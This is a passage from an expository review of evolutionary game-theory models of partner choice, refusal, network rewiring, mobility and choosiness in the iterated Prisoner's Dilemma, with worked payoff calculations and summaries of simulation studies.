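| Memory weight | Tolerance level | Defections a cooperator suffers before refusing | Games two defectors play before refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |
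| 0.7 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 4 | they never refuse |

The standard settings protect even cooperators who never retaliate. Suppose one player who always defects joins 29 who always cooperate. It exploits each of them twice, and then they refuse to play with it. It keeps asking because, after earning 5 twice from each, it still expects about 4. Over 150 rounds it receives 58 payoffs of 5 and roughly 120 refusal payoffs of 1, an average of about 2.3, while the cooperators average about 2.98. Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994), in *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, contrast this with Axelrod's tournaments, where cooperation could not evolve unless players answered defection with defection.

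A more restrained exploiter does much better. Suppose it defects in the first of every three games with an unconditional cooperator and cooperates in the other two. It earns 5, 3 and 3, an average of 3.67, while its victim averages 2. The victim's expectation drops after each defection and partly recovers over the next two games, but never falls below 1.63, just above the tolerance level. The victim therefore has to accept every offer the exploiter makes, although it prefers other partners and stops making offers to the exploiter.

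Tesfatsion's *How Economists Can Get Alife* describes how partner choice helps both cooperators and opportunists. Choosing helps cooperators find one another, and refusing lets them protect themselves without defecting. Persistent defectors end up ostracised without anyone organising it, because one player after another refuses them. But choosing also helps opportunists find the players who are easiest to exploit and form lasting relationships with them.

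### Three kinds of population

To find out which effect is stronger, Ashlock and colleagues let strategies evolve in populations of 30. Each strategy is an automaton with up to 16 states that determines when a player cooperates and keeps track of each partner separately. The strategy doesn't influence whom the player chooses, because all players choose partners by the same rule.

A generation lasts 150 rounds. A player's score is the average of all the payoffs it received, including refusal and isolation payoffs. The 20 players with the highest scores survive, and ten offspring replace the rest. The offspring's strategies recombine those of the survivors, with some mutations. All players forget their past partners before the next generation begins.

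Stanley and colleagues found that cooperation emerged faster with choice and refusal than in a round-robin tournament, where everyone plays everyone. Players in a round-robin have far more games, however, so Ashlock and colleagues consider random partners without refusal a better comparison. The advantage of choice was even larger there. With random partners, many populations never reached full cooperation and instead settled at many different levels of payoff. With choice and refusal, payoffs were higher on average and fell into a few narrow bands:

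| Outcome | What players do | Average payoff | Settings that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-full cooperation | Cooperate from the first game | About 3 | Almost all, especially a low starting expectation |
| Delayed cooperation | Typically defect once with each partner, then cooperate | About 2.7 | A starting expectation of 3 or more and moderate tolerance |
| Isolation | Defect until everyone refuses everyone | About 1.6, the isolation payoff | A high refusal or isolation payoff, or little tolerance |

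At the standard settings, nearly all populations ended up in one of the first two bands. In a few populations, pairs defected two or three times before cooperating. Delaying cooperation reduces players' scores only slightly, and the effect shrinks further as generations get longer, since the delay happens only once per partner.

The starting expectation determines how long players search. If it is above 3, even a cooperative partner is a disappointment, and players keep trying new ones. If it is below 3, a cooperative partner exceeds expectations, and players stay with the first one they find. At exactly 3, cooperators are indifferent and choose one another at random.

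These patterns carry some uncertainty. Ashlock and colleagues simulated 40 populations at each setting, and the results differed somewhat when they repeated the standard settings four times. They warn that 40 runs may not reveal everything that can happen.

### Why some populations end in isolation

Making refusals profitable can produce isolation. At a refusal payoff of 2.75, a defector can keep making offers to a cooperator it has exploited and earn almost as much from each refusal as from mutual cooperation. The payoff it expects from that partner never falls below the tolerance level, so it never stops. The cooperator gets nothing for refusing, scores badly and dies out. When only defectors are left, each pair plays four games and then stops.

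Isolation also became common when players were stricter, but part of this evidence is hard to interpret because Ashlock and colleagues raised the isolation payoff to match the tolerance level whenever they raised the latter. They reasoned that players should not refuse a game that pays more than being alone. At a tolerance level of 2.8, isolation therefore paid 2.8, almost as much as cooperation. The runs with a low memory weight are better evidence that strictness matters, because the isolation payoff stayed at 1.6. At w = 0.4, a cooperator refuses a partner after one defection, and many populations still became isolated.

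Strict cooperators can lose to defectors because, here too, a lone cooperator never makes up for its first-game losses. Two cooperators, however, can keep playing each other and soon outscore the rest. Ashlock and colleagues therefore suggest that the outcome depends partly on how many cooperators there are at the start.

With 16-state strategies, a randomly generated population of 30 contains an average of only 1.47 players who would always cooperate with a copy of themselves. By the binomial formula, about 56% of populations start with at most one. With one-state strategies the average is 7.5, and almost every population starts with several. As this explanation predicts, isolation never occurred in the one-state simulations.

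Ashlock and colleagues also doubled the population to 60, at memory weights of 0.3 and 0.4, and lengthened each generation to 400 rounds so that every player had time to try all the others. No population became isolated. About 20% of populations of that size should still start with at most one self-cooperator, so the initial number of self-cooperators may not fully explain isolation. At these settings, isolation seems to occur mainly in small populations.

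Hauk (1997), in *Leaving the prison*, similarly finds that cooperators do better than defectors as long as there are at least two cooperators. Players in this model are also automata, but the lowest expected payoff they will accept evolves. They sort themselves into groups according to how exploitative they are. In simulations where successful automata reproduced, partner choice also protected cooperation against mutants, even when generations were short.

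Strictness towards new partners matters less if players forgive established ones. With a starting expectation of 1.6 and the other standard settings, a player refuses anyone who exploits it in their first game together. But two games of mutual cooperation raise its expectation to 2.31, and a defection in the third lowers it only to 1.62, which is still tolerable. Isolation was rare when players could forgive a defection after two games of mutual cooperation. At w = 0.6, this requires a starting expectation of at least 2.07, and isolated populations appeared at 1.90 and 2.05 but not at 2.10 or 2.20.

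Isolation is not always permanent either. At the standard settings, Smucker and colleagues followed a population that collapsed into isolation after generation 13. In generation 17, a mutant appeared that defected a few times and then cooperated with one of the existing players. Two generations later, one of its descendants cooperated with its parent from their first game and got others to cooperate. By generation 26, everyone was cooperating.

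### Who plays with whom

Smucker and colleagues ran 100 populations for 250 generations at the standard settings and drew a network for each generation, linking players who had played each other often. About three quarters of the populations ended in full cooperation. Everyone in these populations was linked to everyone else, because cooperators who all expect a payoff of 3 from one another choose partners at random. Each pair played only about ten games per generation, compared with about 150 in the tournaments of Axelrod and others. Partner choice can therefore sustain cooperation with much less repetition.

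More structured networks form when everyone defects in the first game with a partner and cooperates afterwards. A player's expected payoff from a partner falls from 3 to 2.4 after their first game together, so the player prefers people it has not met and tries everyone once. A second game with a partner raises the expected payoff to 2.58, and each further game raises it more, so the player keeps choosing that partner. The population splits into several separate groups, in which linked players have typically played each other more than 130 times.

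A single mutant can reorganise such a population. Ashlock and colleagues use the name Bob for players who open with a defection and Raquel for a mutant who cooperates from the start. A Bob who meets Raquel earns 5, so his expectation of her rises to 3.6 and he chooses her again. Her expectation of him falls to 2.1, so she tries someone else and meets another Bob, who also starts to choose her repeatedly. She never refuses any of them because each defects against her only once. The network becomes a star with Raquel at the centre.

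Raquel loses her first game with each of the 29 Bobs but then cooperates with all of them for most of the generation, averaging about 2.98. The Bobs average about 2.83 because they defect against one another until they find her. Raquel's higher score lets her produce offspring like herself. As the number of Raquels grows, Bobs find one sooner and can exploit several once each. In one run, the Bobs overtook the Raquels when there were six Raquels, who died out in the next generation. The cycle can then start again with a new mutant.

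This cycle depends on how the model measures success. Smucker and colleagues estimate that Raquel plays about 142 cooperative games with each Bob, for a total of more than 12,000 points, while a Bob earns about 450. The model averages points per payoff, which removes nearly all of this difference. If total payoffs determined who reproduced, even six Raquels would stay far ahead of the Bobs, because each would play several games per round and a Bob only about one. Raquels would then probably take over, and the population would become fully cooperative. Averaging therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of being a good partner, which is that more players want to play with you.

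In another kind of network, cooperators whom Smucker and colleagues call "nice guys" all play with one another, and each of the "thugs" around them attaches itself to one nice guy. The thug defects in their first two games, while the nice guy cooperates in the first and retaliates in the second. After that, both cooperate. The thug has earned 5 and then 1, so it expects 2.82 from a further game with the nice guy. That is more than the 2.4 it expects from another thug after one game together, so it goes back to a nice guy and stays. The nice guy has earned 0 and then 1 and expects 1.77, which is just high enough that it has to accept the thug's offer.

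Nice guys would be better off without thugs. Once thugs are present, every nice guy loses its first game with each of them, and those with more thugs attached recover more of the loss through the long cooperation that follows. Thugs do better with more nice guys and fewer other thugs. The numbers of the two types therefore rise and fall in turn, and most mutants that play neither strategy do poorly. Sometimes the central players do not cooperate fully with one another, and the network breaks into separate stars, each with one player at the center and usually three to seven others around it.

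It is unclear how common these networks are. Smucker and colleagues had very little success classifying them automatically and relied on looking at them one by one. Some patterns may depend on details of the program. Players respond to the smallest difference between two expectations, which may be necessary for the stars and the Raquel cycle. In most of the 1996 simulations, older players ranked above younger ones when their scores were tied. When Ashlock and colleagues ranked tied players at random, the payoff bands became less distinct and the Raquel cycle much rarer.

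Smucker and colleagues expect every fully cooperative population to succumb eventually to what amounts to an indirect invasion. The fixed length of a generation is another threat. Two cooperators play only about ten games, so an automaton can count them and defect in the last few, when its partners have few chances left to refuse it. Such players spread until there are too few unsuspecting cooperators left to exploit, and then die out.

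### When tolerance evolves

Ashlock and colleagues also let the tolerance level evolve along with the strategies in 196 populations over 2,000 generations. It settled at an average of about 2.1. Above that level, a single defection ends a cooperator's relationship with a partner. When they let the memory weight evolve instead, it fell to an average below 0.53, which has the same effect.

Despite this strictness, populations with an evolving tolerance level had an average payoff of about 2.8, lower than when Ashlock and colleagues fixed the tolerance level at 1.6. This was partly because more of the populations became isolated. Strictness probably evolves because it does a player little harm while almost everyone cooperates, and it stops an exploiter one game sooner. It does more harm when defections are common, because strict players then refuse partners who would have cooperated later.

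Strictness may not be the general rule. In a later model by Hruschka and Henrich (2006), the successful strategies accept fairly low levels of cooperation from their partners, but tend to defect against strangers once they have enough partners. Hauk's *Leaving the Prison* (1996) also includes an intermediate case, in which players can neither refuse every unacceptable offer nor play with everyone who is willing. When players in that model gradually switch among a fixed set of strategies, partner choice leads to stable cooperation.

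## When do cooperators form clusters that defectors cannot break up?

The networks in these simulations formed because players remembered one another. Cooperators can also cluster without memory or choice. If players copy the neighbours they play with, neighbours tend to share a strategy, and a cooperator in the middle of a cluster meets only cooperators. Defectors can then exploit only the cooperators at the edge. Whether the cluster grows or shrinks depends on what happens there and on whether players can change their neighbours.

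### Clusters on a fixed network

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied networks that never change. Each player has k neighbours and either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. In each step one player dies at random, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their own strategy. Those with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to win. Selection then favours cooperation if

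b/c > k.

A single cooperator among defectors is then more likely to take over the population than a newcomer whose strategy has no effect on payoffs, and a single defector among cooperators is less likely to take over than such a newcomer.

We can see why on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. We subtract the extra 1 from the running example's payoffs, so that a cooperator loses 1 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 3. Suppose a row of cooperators borders a row of defectors.

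If the first defector in its row dies, the last cooperator and the second defector compete for the empty place. The cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3 − 2 = 1, while the defector has none and earns 0. If the last cooperator dies instead, the cooperator behind it, which earns 6 − 2 = 4, competes with the first defector, which earns 3. In both cases the competing cooperator earns 1 more than the defector, or b − 2c more in general, so the cluster tends to grow.

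On larger networks, Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that a cooperator competing for an empty place has on average one more cooperating neighbour than its defecting rival, however large k is. That extra neighbour provides a benefit of b, but cooperating with all k neighbours costs ck. Having more neighbours therefore raises the cost of cooperating without increasing the benefit of being in a cluster. In the running example, where b/c is 3, the benefit exceeds the cost only if each individual has fewer than three neighbours.

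The rule assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on who fills a place, and that the population is much larger than k. In simulations with 100 and 500 players, b/c had to be somewhat higher than k, especially in the smaller population. The rule also worked fairly well when players had different numbers of neighbours and k was the average. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended this work to networks whose links differ in strength, using an "effective degree" instead of the number of neighbours.

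The way players replace one another matters more. If a player compares its neighbours' payoffs with its own before deciding whether to copy one of them, b/c must exceed k + 2. If a successful player reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. On the ring, for example, the cooperator at the edge of a cluster earns 1, while the defector next to it earns 3. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that selection opposes cooperation under this second rule from every starting arrangement, as long as all players have the same number of neighbours, so starting with a large cluster does not help.

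Fixed clusters also seem too weak to explain cooperation in large social networks. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, cite averages of 4 co-authors per mathematician, 15 per biologist, and 30 links per film actor. Under the rule for fixed networks, cooperation among the actors would require a benefit more than 30 times the cost.

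### What changes when links can break?

In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak let players form and break links at rates that depend on their strategies. Two players without a link form one at rate α₁α₂, where each α measures how eagerly that player seeks new links. An existing link breaks at a rate γ, which depends on whether it joins two cooperators, two defectors or one of each.

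Let φ be the share of all possible links of one kind that are in place. Players form such links at rate α₁α₂(1 − φ) and lose them at rate γφ. When the two rates balance,

φ = α₁α₂ / (α₁α₂ + γ).

Now suppose that links reach this balance long before anyone changes strategy. Each player adds up the payoffs from all its links. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, the average payoffs per possible partner are

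V_C = xφ_CC R + (1 − x)φ_CD S and V_D = xφ_CD T + (1 − x)φ_DD P.

These are the random-matching formulas with each payoff multiplied by the share of links in place. When nearly everyone cooperates, only the first term in each formula matters, so a rare defector does worse than the cooperators if

φ_CC R > φ_CD T.

In the running example without the extra 1, R is 2 and T is 3, so the share of possible links that exist must be more than 1.5 times as high between cooperators as between cooperators and defectors. For any donation game, the condition becomes (φ_CC − φ_CD)/φ_CC > c/b. This has the same form as the rule for assortment, but it compares shares of possible links instead of chances of meeting a cooperator.

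Pacheco and colleagues use an eagerness of 0.4 for everyone and the following breaking rates:

| Link between | Breaking rate | Share of possible links in place |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.10 | 62% |
| A cooperator and a defector | 0.80 | 17% |
| Two defectors | 0.32 | 33% |

In a group of 100 cooperators, an additional cooperator would have about 62 links worth 2 each, for a total of 123. A defector would earn more per link, 3, but would have only about 17 links, for a total of 50.

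When cooperators are rare, however, they do worse than defectors. V_C equals V_D when cooperators make up 19% of the population. Above that share they take over completely, and below it they die out.

Adding 1 to every payoff matters here because each player's payoffs are summed over its links. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, every link is worth 1 more, so players gain more from having many links. Established cooperators then resist defectors more easily, because links between cooperators need to be only 4/3 as common as links between cooperators and defectors. But links between defectors now have a positive payoff too, and cooperators must make up 22% of the population before they start to spread.

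If strategies change much faster than links, the network is effectively fixed. Pacheco and colleagues started simulations with 100 players, half of them cooperators, who were all linked to one another. The cooperators lost when links changed slowly relative to strategies, as they do under random matching, and nearly always won when links changed quickly. The outcome switched within a tenfold range of the ratio between the speeds of link and strategy change.

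### When new links are too easy to get

Fast linking does not mean that players should find new partners as easily as possible. Suppose links with defectors last 1/p as long as links between cooperators, and everyone is equally eager. Write θ for the average lifetime of a link between cooperators multiplied by the rate at which such links form. The condition for resisting rare defectors in the running example then becomes

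p > (3 + θ)/2.

At θ = 1, half of all possible links between cooperators are in place, and cooperators resist defectors if their links with defectors last less than half as long as their links with each other. At θ = 9, 90% of the possible links between cooperators are in place, but links with defectors must last less than a sixth as long, because a defector who loses a link can replace it almost at once.

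With p = 8, as in the table above, easier linking also raises the share that cooperators need to get started:

| θ | Possible links between cooperators in place | Share of population cooperators must exceed | Payoff per possible partner if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 9% | 0.40 |
| 1.6 | 62% | 19% | 1.23 |
| 9 | 90% | 71% | 1.80 |

Scarce links make cooperation easier to start and maintain, but cooperators then miss many good games with one another. Search time involves a similar trade-off in the models where players have one partner at a time.

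### Many links or good links?

Cooperators can eliminate defectors in the linking model because a defector whose partner leaves has fewer games until it forms another link. In the 2014 model of Izquierdo and colleagues, cooperators could only make defectors rare, because a defector whose partner leaves plays somebody else in the next round and so has as many games as a cooperator.

If the links stay the same but a player's success depends on its average payoff per link, a rare defector among cooperators averages 3 while they average 2, and having fewer links does not hurt it. By the formulas above, the cooperators' share then grows only while it is between about 17% and 73%. The population again settles at a mixture.

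Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, simulated both ways of counting. Their players compared themselves with neighbours instead of with anyone in the population, so the figures of 17% and 73% do not apply exactly to their model. Cooperation survived under both ways of counting if links changed fast enough and the population started with enough cooperators, though averaging made it slightly harder to maintain.

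When Yoshino and Masuda varied the model, cooperation still survived if some players formed far more links than others or if the network started out sparse. It also survived, under narrower conditions, when links between two cooperators broke more readily than links between two defectors, as long as mixed links broke most readily of all. Cooperation was still hard to achieve, even with changing links, when players replaced a random neighbour after reproducing.

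Chavalarias, in *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks*, puts similar weight on the number of games. Players keep an address book of others who have cooperated with them. Each round, a player approaches one other player, usually from its address book, and must also play everyone who approaches it. Cooperation can still emerge from a population of defectors, and Chavalarias attributes this more to cooperators' larger number of games than to any closed group among them.

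Adding up payoffs makes sense where players can maintain many relationships at once, as with trading partners. Averaging them better fits cases where time is limited and a new relationship replaces an old one. The claim that cooperators can drive out the last defectors therefore depends on how much a defector's payoff falls when it loses a link.

### How fast must players rewire?

Santos and colleagues kept the total number of links constant, so a player could drop a neighbour only by linking to someone else. At the start, their 1,000 players had equal numbers of links, and half of them cooperated. In the hardest Prisoner's Dilemma they studied, the benefit was twice the cost.

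The simulation alternates at random between two kinds of event:

1. In an imitation event, a player compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy. The better the neighbour has done, the more likely this is.
2. In a linking event, two neighbours review their link. Each is satisfied if the other cooperates. A dissatisfied player wants to move its end of the link from the current partner to one of that partner's other neighbours.

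If a cooperator wants to leave a defector who wants to keep the link, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to get its way. If two linked defectors are both dissatisfied, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to keep the link and redirect it to a new partner.

A player looking for a new partner can often find a good one among a defector's neighbours, because defectors also try to link to cooperators. The player needs no information about the rest of the population to do this.

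When players had 30 links on average, cooperators wiped out defectors once there were more than about four linking events for every imitation event. Each linking event involves two players, so at that threshold an average player reviewed only about eight links, rather than all 30, for each time it considered changing its strategy. The benefit of cooperation was only twice the cost, which would have been far too small to sustain cooperation on a fixed network with so many links.

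The necessary speed of relinking rose with the number of links per player, since each had more bad ones to replace. It also rose when payoffs had more influence on decisions. This influence was weak in the main simulations, where a player who earned 30 more than a neighbour had only a 54% chance of winning a dispute over their link or of passing on its strategy. Four linking events per imitation would not be enough if players responded strongly to differences in payoff.

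Near the critical rewiring speed, the few cooperators who survived attracted links from everyone around them and became hubs, which made the network most unequal. With faster rewiring, more cooperators survived and competed for links, so the network was somewhat less unequal.

### When defectors rewire too

The defectors in these simulations had the same freedom to choose partners as the cooperators. They left other defectors, tried to hold on to their victims, and could attach to cooperators who could not refuse them. A successful defector was also more likely to win a dispute with a victim who wanted to leave.

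Defectors still lost when rewiring was fast, because both partners are satisfied with a link only when both cooperate. Such a link stays in place until one of them changes strategy, while any other link may move again. When a cooperator moves a link from a defector to another cooperator, the defector loses a link and the two cooperators keep the new one. Links between cooperators thus stop being rewired, much as pairs of cooperators leave the matching pool.

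Defectors could do better by seeking new partners more actively than cooperators do. Cooperators would still drop them just as quickly, but the defectors would replace their lost links faster. In Pacheco and colleagues' model, with the breaking rates above and the running example without the extra 1, cooperators need 43% of the population to gain ground when defectors are twice as eager to form links, instead of 19%. If defectors are more than about three and a half times as eager, they can invade even a fully cooperative population.

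### Moving away from a defector

A player who moves away from defectors also leaves cooperative neighbours behind, so moving is less selective than rewiring. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports an experiment in which letting people move while playing produced no apparent increase in cooperation, mainly because they couldn't make and break links one at a time.

Random movement can also break up a cluster. In *Does mobility decrease cooperation?*, Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon placed cooperators and defectors on a square grid with some empty sites. In each round, players earned payoffs from their nearest neighbours, copied the most successful player nearby, and then, with probability m, tried to move to a random empty site, regardless of how their neighbours had behaved.

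On a sparsely occupied grid, isolated groups of cooperators survived if nobody moved, but any movement brought defectors to them and destroyed cooperation. On fuller grids, cooperation was higher at m = 0.1 than without movement over a broad range of densities. At m = 1, it was lower than without movement at every density. A little movement may help cooperators join up and spread, while constant movement mixes the population until players meet almost at random.

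Movement helped cooperators much more when players moved after playing but before copying. With 24% of the sites occupied, the population went from all defectors to all cooperators as movement increased. A patch of two cooperators could take over a population of defectors, and was more likely to do so when players moved more, unless the grid was too full for them to move.

Vainstein and colleagues show that cooperation can survive random movement, but not that such movement usually helps. Their payoffs, like those in Szabó and Hauert's simulations, also favour cooperators somewhat because S equals P.

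*Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis 2015) describes Athena Aktipis's 2004 model of the Walk Away rule, in which cooperators move to another place after a partner defects and otherwise stay. These cooperators did better than Tit-for-Tat and all the other strategies in the simulation, except when new partners were easy to find, in which case defectors did better. This exception fits Enquist and Leimar's condition for free riders.

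Aktipis points out that Enquist and Leimar concluded that mobility restricts cooperation, while Aktipis's own study concluded that it can create the conditions for cooperation. Different rules for ending partnerships may explain part of the disagreement. Enquist and Leimar's partnerships had a maximum length, so even two cooperators eventually had to search again. Aktipis's pairs stayed together until someone left or an outside event separated them, which made good partnerships more valuable.

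A player who leaves a partner gives up more payoff when other players are far away. *The opportunity cost of walking away in the spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2019) reports that Walk Away cooperators do worse as the population becomes sparser and players make more mistakes. A player who leaves a good partner over one accidental defection may wander for a long time before finding another. In direct competition, Walk Away cooperators regularly did worse than cooperators who never left.

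Mobility can also evolve, which might make cooperators better at escaping or defectors better at catching them. In grid simulations, Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013) found that cooperation survived in a continuing chase between the two (*Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*). Cooperation can therefore last in a population even if no cluster stays in one place.

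### Leaving a group

In a group, a player cannot leave a defector without also leaving any cooperators who stay. Aktipis applied the Walk Away rule to groups in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011). The groups play a public goods game in which only cooperators contribute. Each player stays if its group is cooperative enough and otherwise wanders until it finds another group.

At first there were many small groups that soon broke up, and defectors were common. As cooperators became more numerous, groups grew larger and lasted longer, and players moved less. Low tolerance for defectors worked best for cooperators, but according to Aktipis, they did better than defectors under most conditions as long as they left groups that were more than half defectors. Players with low tolerance moved often at first but rarely by the end, because selection had by then made most groups acceptable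 to them.

Cooperators may cluster without judging their groups. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* describes mobile groups that repeatedly split and merge. Simple local movements sorted cooperators into groups with other cooperators, without players using any information about anyone's strategy.

A large group of cooperators is harder to assemble from strangers than a pair. If cooperators make up half the matching pool, a cooperator's next partner is also a cooperator half the time, but in a group of five, the other four are all cooperators only one time in 16. A large group is also more likely to lose a member. If players live 50 rounds on average, a pair stays intact for an average of about 25 rounds, and a group of five for only about ten.

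Qu, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *How Group Cohesion Promotes the Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Game*, simulated groups of five in a version of the 2014 model. Each player always cooperates or always defects, and leaves if the number of defectors among the other four exceeds its personal limit. They compared two rules for what happens when a member leaves or dies. Under one, the whole group breaks up. Under the other, which they call group cohesion, those who want to stay remain together and strangers from the pool fill the empty places.

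| Expected lifetime (rounds) | Group breaks up | Remaining members stay together |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Defectors dominate | Defectors dominate |
| 200 | About 30% cooperators | More than half cooperators |
| 1,000 | Cooperators dominate | Cooperators dominate |

These lifetimes are far longer than the 7.5 rounds that pairs need in the running example, but the payoffs differ, so the comparison is rough.

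Where cooperation succeeded, the most common strategy was to cooperate and accept no defectors. But cooperators who accepted one defector always became common first. When half the available players are defectors, the other four members of a group of five include at most one defector about 31% of the time, but no defectors only 6% of the time. The more tolerant cooperators could therefore settle in a group earlier, although a defector in the group could exploit them. Once cooperators were more common, the stricter strategy did better.

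According to Qu and colleagues, cohesion helped because players who stayed together, including many defectors, were no longer among the single players looking for a group. Strict cooperators who had left a bad group were then more likely to meet one another.

However, cohesion does not let a group expel members or vet newcomers. When one member of a fully cooperative group dies and a defector takes its place, each strict cooperator leaves separately, so a single replacement can scatter four cooperators. The group could avoid this if it could either expel the defector or refuse it entry.

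*Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations* reports that preferential links between cooperators help cooperation most in medium-sized groups, so smaller groups may not always be better.

### Forgiving friends and cheating strangers

Strangers threaten any cluster whose members cannot refuse to play with them. Hruschka and Henrich (2006), in *Friendship, cliquishness, and the emergence of cooperation*, describe a strategy that counters this threat by cooperating with friends and defecting against most others.

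Each player in their simulations can remember up to three partners and keeps a score for each. In every round, players first try to pair up with remembered partners who also remember them. Chance pairs everyone who is left over. After each game with a partner, the score changes as follows:

new score = d × old score + (1 − d) × latest payoff as a share of the highest possible payoff.

A stranger starts with a score of zero and can enter a player's memory only after cooperating. If a partner's score falls below the player's threshold, the player forgets that partner.

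Cooperative players always intend to cooperate with remembered partners. They also cooperate with strangers while they have room in memory for another partner. Once their memory is full, they defect against strangers with a probability that Hruschka and Henrich call cliquishness. This probability, the threshold and the weight d all evolve, and mutations can turn cooperators into unconditional defectors and vice versa.

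The successful strategies, which Hruschka and Henrich call cliquers, defected against strangers about 80% to 90% of the time when their memory was full. Their thresholds were below 0.2, and they typically gave about half the weight to past experience.

With d = 0.5, a threshold of 0.15 and the payoffs of the running example, where the highest payoff is 4, a long-standing friend who has always cooperated has a score close to 0.75. Two defections in a row lower the score to 0.375 and then to about 0.19, which is still above the threshold. A third lowers it to about 0.09 and ends the friendship. A new friend who has cooperated only once starts from 0.375, so two defections in a row end the friendship. Cliquers therefore forgive old friends more readily than new ones, without counting favours or keeping a record of each game.

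This also affects how long relationships last. In one set of results, about 11% of relationships that reached a second game ended there, and about 9% of the rest ended after the third. After roughly ten games, the chance of ending before the next was only about 4%. Most models of repeated games instead assume that this chance is the same in every round.

By defecting against strangers, cliquers avoid being exploited by strangers who defect and gain at the expense of strangers who cooperate. They also leave defectors with fewer victims in the pool of unpaired players. The late cooperators in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model also make starting over with a stranger less rewarding, but cliquers cooperate with new partners at once as long as they still need friends.

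Hruschka and Henrich tested whether cliquers could spread from small numbers by putting them into populations of defectors without further mutation. When the benefit was two or four times the cost, as few as eight cliquers consistently took over a population of 400, even when 5% of intended moves went wrong.

Out-for-tat players, who abandon a partner after one defection and always cooperate with strangers, depended much more on error-free play. Without errors, they also grew from 1% of the population and took over. When 5% of attempts to meet a preferred partner failed, they settled into a mixture with defectors, making up 42% of the population when the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost and 56% when it was four times its cost. When 5% of moves also went wrong, the defectors wiped them out.

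Errors also help explain why strictness evolved in Ashlock and colleagues' simulations but forgiveness evolved in Hruschka and Henrich's. Ashlock and colleagues' players never defected by accident. When Hruschka and Henrich raised the rate of accidental moves from zero to just 1%, the threshold dropped sharply and the weight given to past experience rose sharply.

A player with several friends can still meet one of them when an attempt to meet another fails. When 70% of attempts to meet a friend failed, cooperators who could remember fewer than three partners had no advantage over defectors. With three friends, the chance that every attempt fails is 34%, compared with 70% for one friend. When attempts seldom failed, a second or third friend made little difference.

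Hruschka and Henrich tested cliquers against part-time defectors, who form friendships but defect with some probability. Cliquers still made up 86% to 97% of the population whenever cooperation produced a net benefit. It is less certain that cliquers could resist defectors who build up a friendship by cooperating and then exploit the friend's forgiveness, because the model did not include them. They expect thresholds to rise if such players exist.

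### How quickly to leave, and whom to let in

Cooperators who leave too readily after a defection also lose good partners who defected by mistake. Suppose two cooperators each have an expected lifetime of 50 rounds and defect by mistake 5% of the time. If each leaves after a single defection, their partnership lasts about 7.5 rounds on average, compared with 25 if neither made mistakes. If they leave only after the same partner defects twice in a row, it lasts about 23 rounds. However, this more tolerant rule lets a real defector exploit each of them twice before they leave.

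In a large group, strictness breaks up even more good relationships, because any member's mistake may make all the others leave. If each player defects by accident 5% of the time, a pair has a 90% chance of getting through a round without a mistake, while a group of five has a 77% chance. Qu and colleagues' finding that zero tolerance wins therefore depends on players never defecting by accident. Groups with frequent mistakes would probably need some forgiveness or a way to remove one member without dissolving.

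Clusters face a similar compromise over admitting strangers. Easy entry gives defectors a steady supply of victims, as the linking model shows, but a cluster that never admits anyone shrinks as its members die. A cliquer who has lost a friend cooperates with the next stranger, risking being exploited once to replace the friend, while a cliquer with enough friends has little to gain from that risk.

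## Does being choosy make partners more generous?

Most of the players so far could only cooperate or defect, but in many relationships a partner can also do a little more or a little less. Players then differ in how much effort they give and in their choosiness, which is the least effort they will accept from a partner without leaving.

### Effort and choosiness as separate traits

McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008), in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, simulated a population in which both traits evolve. Each player inherits a level of effort and choosiness and keeps both for life, whatever its partners do. Players interact in pairs, and after each round a player leaves if its partner's effort is below its own choosiness. Both then get new partners at random. The University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy* adds that finding a new partner reduces a player's payoff.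 These losses add up for players whose partners keep leaving them, as Yam explains in *Choosiness for Cooperation*.

Payoffs depend on the efforts of both partners, and each does best by making no effort and letting the other do the work. The running example extends easily to a game of this kind:

payoff = 3 × partner's effort − (own effort)².

If the only possible efforts are 0 and 1, this is the running example without the extra 1. With efforts in between and above, the payoffs when both partners do the same are:

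| Effort of each partner | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |

The first bit of effort barely lowers a player's payoff, but each further bit lowers it more. Two partners do best when each puts in an effort of 1.5, and at 3 the loss from effort cancels the whole benefit. A player who cannot lose their partner does best at 0, whatever the partner does.

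### When leaving is worth the trouble

According to the University of Bristol, a player gains by leaving a partner only if better partners are available and enough time is left to benefit from one. Suppose a player's partner makes an effort of 1. In the matching pool, a third of players make an effort of 1, a third make s more, and a third make s less. Nobody else is choosy, so a better partner will stay.

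A new partner who gives s more is worth an extra 3s per round for as long as the pair lasts, which is 1/(1 − q) rounds on average. One who gives s less costs the player 3s, but only for one round, because the player can leave again. Each has a probability of one third, so leaving pays if finding a new partner costs less than

s/(1 − q) − s = sq/(1 − q).

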